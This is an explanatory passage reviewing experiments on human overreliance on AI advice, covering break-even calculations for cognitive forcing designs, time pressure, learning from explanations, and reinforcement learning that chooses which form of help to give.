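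We don't know whether this applies to experts. Doctors are used to referring difficult cases, and some radiologists in Fogliato's study asked for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They could do that because they had formed their own view from the X-ray, whereas someone trying to remember a uniform in a film may have had no view to compare with the model's answer.

### Which findings carry over

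The best-supported finding for both laypeople and doctors is that wrong advice does harm. It lowered laypeople's accuracy in judging moles, and physicians reading chest X-rays did far worse with wrong advice than with right advice. There is also good evidence that laypeople accept more wrong advice when they read a language model's reasons for it, but whether explanations have this effect on doctors is unsettled. The X-ray experiment had no group without an explanation, and the primary-care doctors were so rarely right on their own that their accuracy could hardly fall.

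Both the primary-care doctors and the physicians with a language model performed far worse than the AI did alone, a problem that is easy to miss in experiments where the AI is no better than its users. Designs that make people slower to accept advice, such as cognitive forcing and hidden recommendations, might make the problem worse. They are therefore safer for a patient using a persuasive chatbot than for a doctor whose AI is much more accurate than she is, unless they also help her recognise when the AI is right.

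The radiology experiment is encouraging for checkable explanations, but its participants were specialists reading the kind of image they know best. Miller's proposal has the least evidence from experts. The closest case is the Norwegian clinicians who used a graph to review videos of babies, but they could also see the system's prediction.

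## Is less overreliance worth the time and effort it costs?

A design that stops a dermatologist from accepting a classifier's wrong diagnosis may also slow her down whenever the classifier is right. Most experiments on reliance score only the current decision, so they ignore this delay. Some researchers want to count her time as well, because other patients are waiting. Others care most about what she learns, because she may later have to diagnose a lesion without the classifier or notice that it has failed. A good classifier's recommendation, given without an explanation, helps her decide accurately and quickly but may teach her nothing. An explanation that leaves her to work out the answer may teach her more, but at some risk to her current patient.

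### When does caution pay?

Even if accuracy is the only aim, reducing overreliance can cost more than it gains. Suppose a design prevents 16 wrong acceptances in every 100 cases of wrong advice, but also makes people reject some right advice. Assume for now that both kinds of error are equally bad and that everyone who avoids a wrong acceptance finds the right answer. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the design stops paying when the number of extra rejections per 100 cases of right advice reaches

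$$x = 16 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An AI that is 75% accurate gives wrong advice in 250 of 1,000 cases, so the design prevents 40 mistakes. The AI gives right advice in the other 750 cases, and rejecting 5.3% of that advice adds 40 mistakes. The last column of the table assumes that the design makes people wait 30 seconds on every case and causes no extra rejections.

| AI accuracy | Wrong acceptances prevented per 1,000 cases | Break-even rejections per 100 cases of right advice | Waiting time per mistake prevented |
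|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 5.3 | 12.5 minutes |
| 90% | 16 | 1.8 | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 5.2 hours |

The figure of 16 comes from the forcing designs in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People using those designs also seemed to lose about five right answers per 100 cases of right advice, which roughly cancelled the benefit with an AI that was 75% accurate. With an AI that was 99% accurate, the designs would do more harm than good if they led people to reject even one right recommendation in 600. People might also respond differently to an AI that almost never fails, so the figure of 16 may not apply.

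Both assumptions can be relaxed by adding two numbers to the formula:

$$x = 16 \times s \times k \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here $s$ is the share of cases in which a person who is kept from accepting wrong advice reaches the right answer, and $k$ is how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. With two possible answers, $s$ is 1, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With seven possible diagnoses, a dermatologist who rightly rejects "melanoma" may choose another wrong diagnosis. If this happens half the time, the break-even rates fall by half, to 2.7, 0.9 and 0.08. Rejecting right advice, however, always leads to a wrong answer when only one answer is right.

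The value of $k$ depends on what the classifier recommends. Suppose that it only distinguishes melanomas from moles, and that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as removing a mole. If the classifier labels a lesion a mole, accepting wrong advice means missing a melanoma, so $k$ is 20. Even if 99% of these all-clears are right, a pause is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 3.2 extra rejections per 100. If the classifier labels the lesion a melanoma, rejecting right advice means missing a melanoma, so $k$ is 1/20. If 75% of these warnings are right, the pause is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 0.27 extra rejections per 100. A hospital could therefore have good reason to make the dermatologist pause before she accepts an all-clear, but no reason to do so before she accepts a warning.

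### Advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured time as well as accuracy. Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. They could give one alien tranquillizers if it had migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure was not among its listed symptoms, so participants had to infer it from another rule. When an alien had two acceptable medicines, the one that accounted for more symptoms scored a full point and the other scored half a point.

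The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Its explanation named the symptom it had inferred, which people could check against the rules. One group had no AI, one saw the advice immediately, and one saw it after giving a first answer. A fourth got a random mix of all three.

In a first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without time pressure, in turn. Those who started under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes under only one condition. Those under pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though nothing happened if they ran over.

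| | Score, no pressure | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, under pressure | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice immediately | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the three forms of AI help did not differ significantly in score, time or overreliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately were significantly faster than the other two groups with AI help and overrelied significantly more, but scored about the same. The scores were similar partly because accepting the second-best medicine counted as overreliance but still earned half a point.

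At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice immediately would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score 22 points. Someone who answered first would treat about 22 aliens and score 17. The faster person would also lose about eight points to mistakes, compared with five for the slower person. If patients get worse while they wait, as they may in an emergency room, the faster design is probably better despite its higher overreliance. The extra mistakes are harder to justify if patients can safely come back the next day.

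### People who overrely

Swaroop's group then split participants in half by how often they overrelied. Only the half that overrelied less achieved complementary performance. This follows partly from how the groups were defined, since people who accept fewer wrong answers will usually score higher. But the result was nearly the same when the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and looked at their scores in the last ten. People who overrelied early also tended to keep doing so, and they answered faster.

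Neither need for cognition nor any of the five standard personality traits, measured by questionnaire, significantly predicted who would overrely. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could instead track how someone uses its advice and adapt as it goes.

They explored this idea among people who received a random mix of help under time pressure. On hard questions, people who tended to overrely scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy questions, answering first only slowed them down. People who overrelied less scored about the same on hard questions either way, and were faster with immediate advice. So a short delay may be worthwhile only for some people on some questions. However, this analysis covered only about a quarter of the people under time pressure, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

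### Learning from the AI's explanations

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from an AI that helps them make decisions, as colleagues often learn from each other. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants met each fact three times, first without help, then with some form of help, then without help again.

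The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved between the first and last questions:

$$\frac{\text{last score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Each of three experiments compared one kind of AI help with a baseline in which people learned only whether their answer was right. The researchers calculated a person's gain by dividing the rise in their score by the most it could have risen, so going from 50% to 75% would be a gain of 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the change by the first score instead. They calculated the immediate benefit of the help in the same way, using the score on the middle question.

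| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning with AI help | Learning in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| First answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate choices, but people learned significantly more than in the baseline condition only when they got an explanation without a recommendation. A replication with new participants gave the same result. Someone who reads that avocados contain a lot of fat still has to find the avocado and choose a meal, and this small effort may be why they remember the fact.

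People learned nothing extra when they answered first, which is more surprising because cognitive forcing is supposed to make them think about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that such designs reduce overreliance because people reflect more on what they already know, not because they combine it with the AI's information. If so, a design can protect people from the AI's mistakes without making them any better at the task.

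The AI was always right, so these experiments cannot show whether explanations without recommendations also lead people to accept mistakes. Different participants received each kind of help, and the screen drew more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone. Participants answered the last question in the same short session, so they may have forgotten the facts by the next day.

### Explaining the mistake someone is about to make

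If people learn only when the AI withholds its answer, learning will often conflict with speed or accuracy. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to avoid this conflict by keeping the AI's recommendation but changing the explanation. They worry about people losing skills, and cite workers who had lost accounting skills, which became apparent only when they no longer had a system they had used for years.

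The study's 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, Pilates. The new kind of explanation began with the mistake that people were most likely to make. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for Natalie's flexibility. To predict such mistakes, the researchers trained a simple model on choices that laypeople had made without help. A language model turned the differences between the two exercises into sentences.

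Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right about ten of the middle 14. After adjusting for their scores on the first five questions, people who had seen ordinary explanations got 39% of the last five right, and those who had seen their likely mistake explained got 47%. People who had never had help got 32%. While they had the AI's help, the two groups that saw explanations were about equally accurate (58% and 56%). Explaining people's likely mistakes therefore improved their skills more than ordinary explanations did, without a clear loss of accuracy, although the difference of eight percentage points is less than half a question out of five.

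It is less clear that predicting the mistake made the difference. Another group saw the AI's choice compared with a random exercise and scored 41% afterwards, which was not quite significantly different from 47%. A further group chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. Although this should be the ideal comparison, because the system did not have to guess what they were thinking, their later score of 43% was not significantly different from that of people who saw ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less in control than people who saw their likely mistake before choosing.

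The new explanations did not reduce overreliance, which was 58% with both them and ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, the exercise it compared with its own choice was usually even worse, so the comparison made the AI's mistake look good. Across all the groups with AI help, people chose the right exercise in only 14% of these cases, while people without help chose it in 29%. With unaided accuracy this low, many people who rejected the AI's suggestion would have chosen another wrong exercise, which is why $s$ matters in the break-even formula.

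### Choosing the help for each person and case

No single form of help has served every aim, so a system might choose a different one for each case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to do this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the most reward in each situation. "Offline" means that it learns from existing records instead of experimenting on people.

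Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The program described each situation, or state, by five facts:

- whether the participant was high or low in need for cognition;
- which of four concepts the question depended on (intensity, goal, safety or a medical condition);
- whether the AI was right;
- how well the participant had done on that concept so far;
- how well the participant had done on the opening questions.

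The first, third, fourth and fifth facts each had two possible values, which makes 64 states in all. In each state, the program could take one of four actions. It could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The reward was

$$r = (1-w)\,y_{\text{now}} + w\,y_{\text{later}}$$

where $y_{\text{now}}$ is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, $y_{\text{later}}$ is 1 if she later answers a question on the same concept correctly without help, and $w$ is the weight given to learning. Setting $w$ to 0 makes the program care only about the current decision, and setting it to 1 makes it care only about learning.

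The researchers first collected records from 142 people who had received randomly assigned help. From these, the program estimated $Q(s,h)$, the total reward to expect from giving help $h$ in state $s$. It started with rough estimates and corrected them each time it went through the records:

$$Q(s,h) \leftarrow Q(s,h) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{h'} Q(s',h') - Q(s,h)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the participant's next state and $h'$ is any help the program could give there. The number $\alpha$ controls the size of each correction, and $\gamma$ controls how much future rewards count. The program ignored future rewards when optimizing for accuracy ($\gamma = 0$) and gave them almost full weight when optimizing for learning ($\gamma = 0.99$). In each state, it chose the help with the highest estimate.

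In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with the program that aimed for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, they were also more accurate with it than with explanations alone or randomly chosen help. Some participants achieved complementary performance. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the program's help and 59% without it, while the AI was right 71% of the time.

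Aiming for learning mostly did not work. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from the program that aimed for learning than from the one that aimed for accuracy, but no more than from ordinary recommendations with explanations. In the second, no program produced significantly more learning than any other. Buçinca and colleagues also tried giving accuracy and learning equal weight, and this version did about as well on each aim as the programs devoted to it. This is only weak evidence that the two aims don't conflict, because the programs devoted to learning did not produce significantly more of it than the others.

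A comparison between two fixed forms of help showed the conflict more clearly. People low in need for cognition learned more when they always saw only an explanation than when they also saw a recommendation, but they also overrelied more. Gajos and Mamykina could not have found this increase in overreliance because their AI never made a mistake. The increase also counts against the idea that people overrely only because they don't think. These participants apparently thought about the explanation enough to learn from it, and found it convincing even when it pointed to the wrong answer.

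### Does adapting the help remove the conflict?

The program that aimed for accuracy owed much of its success to having information about when the AI was wrong. In those cases it usually withheld the advice. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button instead, but they pressed it only 21% of the time (compared with 52% for the others), so they usually didn't see the advice either. A program that always has this information can keep people from accepting wrong advice without making them reject any right advice. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a real system would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence.

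An imperfect confidence signal can still help. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and half its mistakes fall among the fifth of cases where it is least confident, so it is right only 75% of the time there. If people pause only on those cases, the break-even rate there rises from 1.8 rejections per 100 to 5.3. Over 1,000 cases, the pauses would take 100 minutes instead of 500 and would prevent eight of the 16 mistakes that pausing on every case would prevent. But selective pausing would not protect people from mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, and confidence can be a useless guide, as it was on the deception tasks.

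Changing the help from case to case may also change how people respond to it. In Swaroop's second experiment, people without time pressure overrelied more on immediate advice when they got it on only some questions than when they got it on all of them. Training a program on data from people who received random help already accounts for some of this effect, but people might react differently to a program that withholds advice whenever its confidence is low. They could reasonably conclude that any advice it gives is safe to follow.

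Adapting the help therefore reduces the conflict between accuracy and time, but only as far as the system can tell which cases are risky. It does less for the conflict between accuracy and learning, because the gains and losses fall on different people. If a dermatologist learns by working from an explanation alone, her current patient bears the risk of a mistake, while her later patients benefit. Medical training already involves this trade-off, but there a supervisor can step in.

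### Who should set the aim?

Someone has to choose $w$, the weight given to learning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use a system, rather than their managers, should choose its aims. They also want users to control what personal information the system records, because an employer could use a measure such as need for cognition to discriminate against staff.

This is a good argument about exercise quizzes and a worker's own skills, but a dermatologist's choice also affects her patients. A hospital could set a minimum accuracy for each kind of lesion and, as long as she meets it, let her decide whether to spend her time learning or seeing more patients. Patients would need some say in the minimum, because a short-staffed hospital has its own reasons to prefer speed.

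She would also need measurements of what each design does, because her impressions may mislead her. In the study of likely mistakes, people who felt more competent had not learned more. In the second reinforcement-learning experiment, people high in need for cognition believed they had learned more from the program designed for accuracy than from the one designed for learning. Their test scores showed no such difference.
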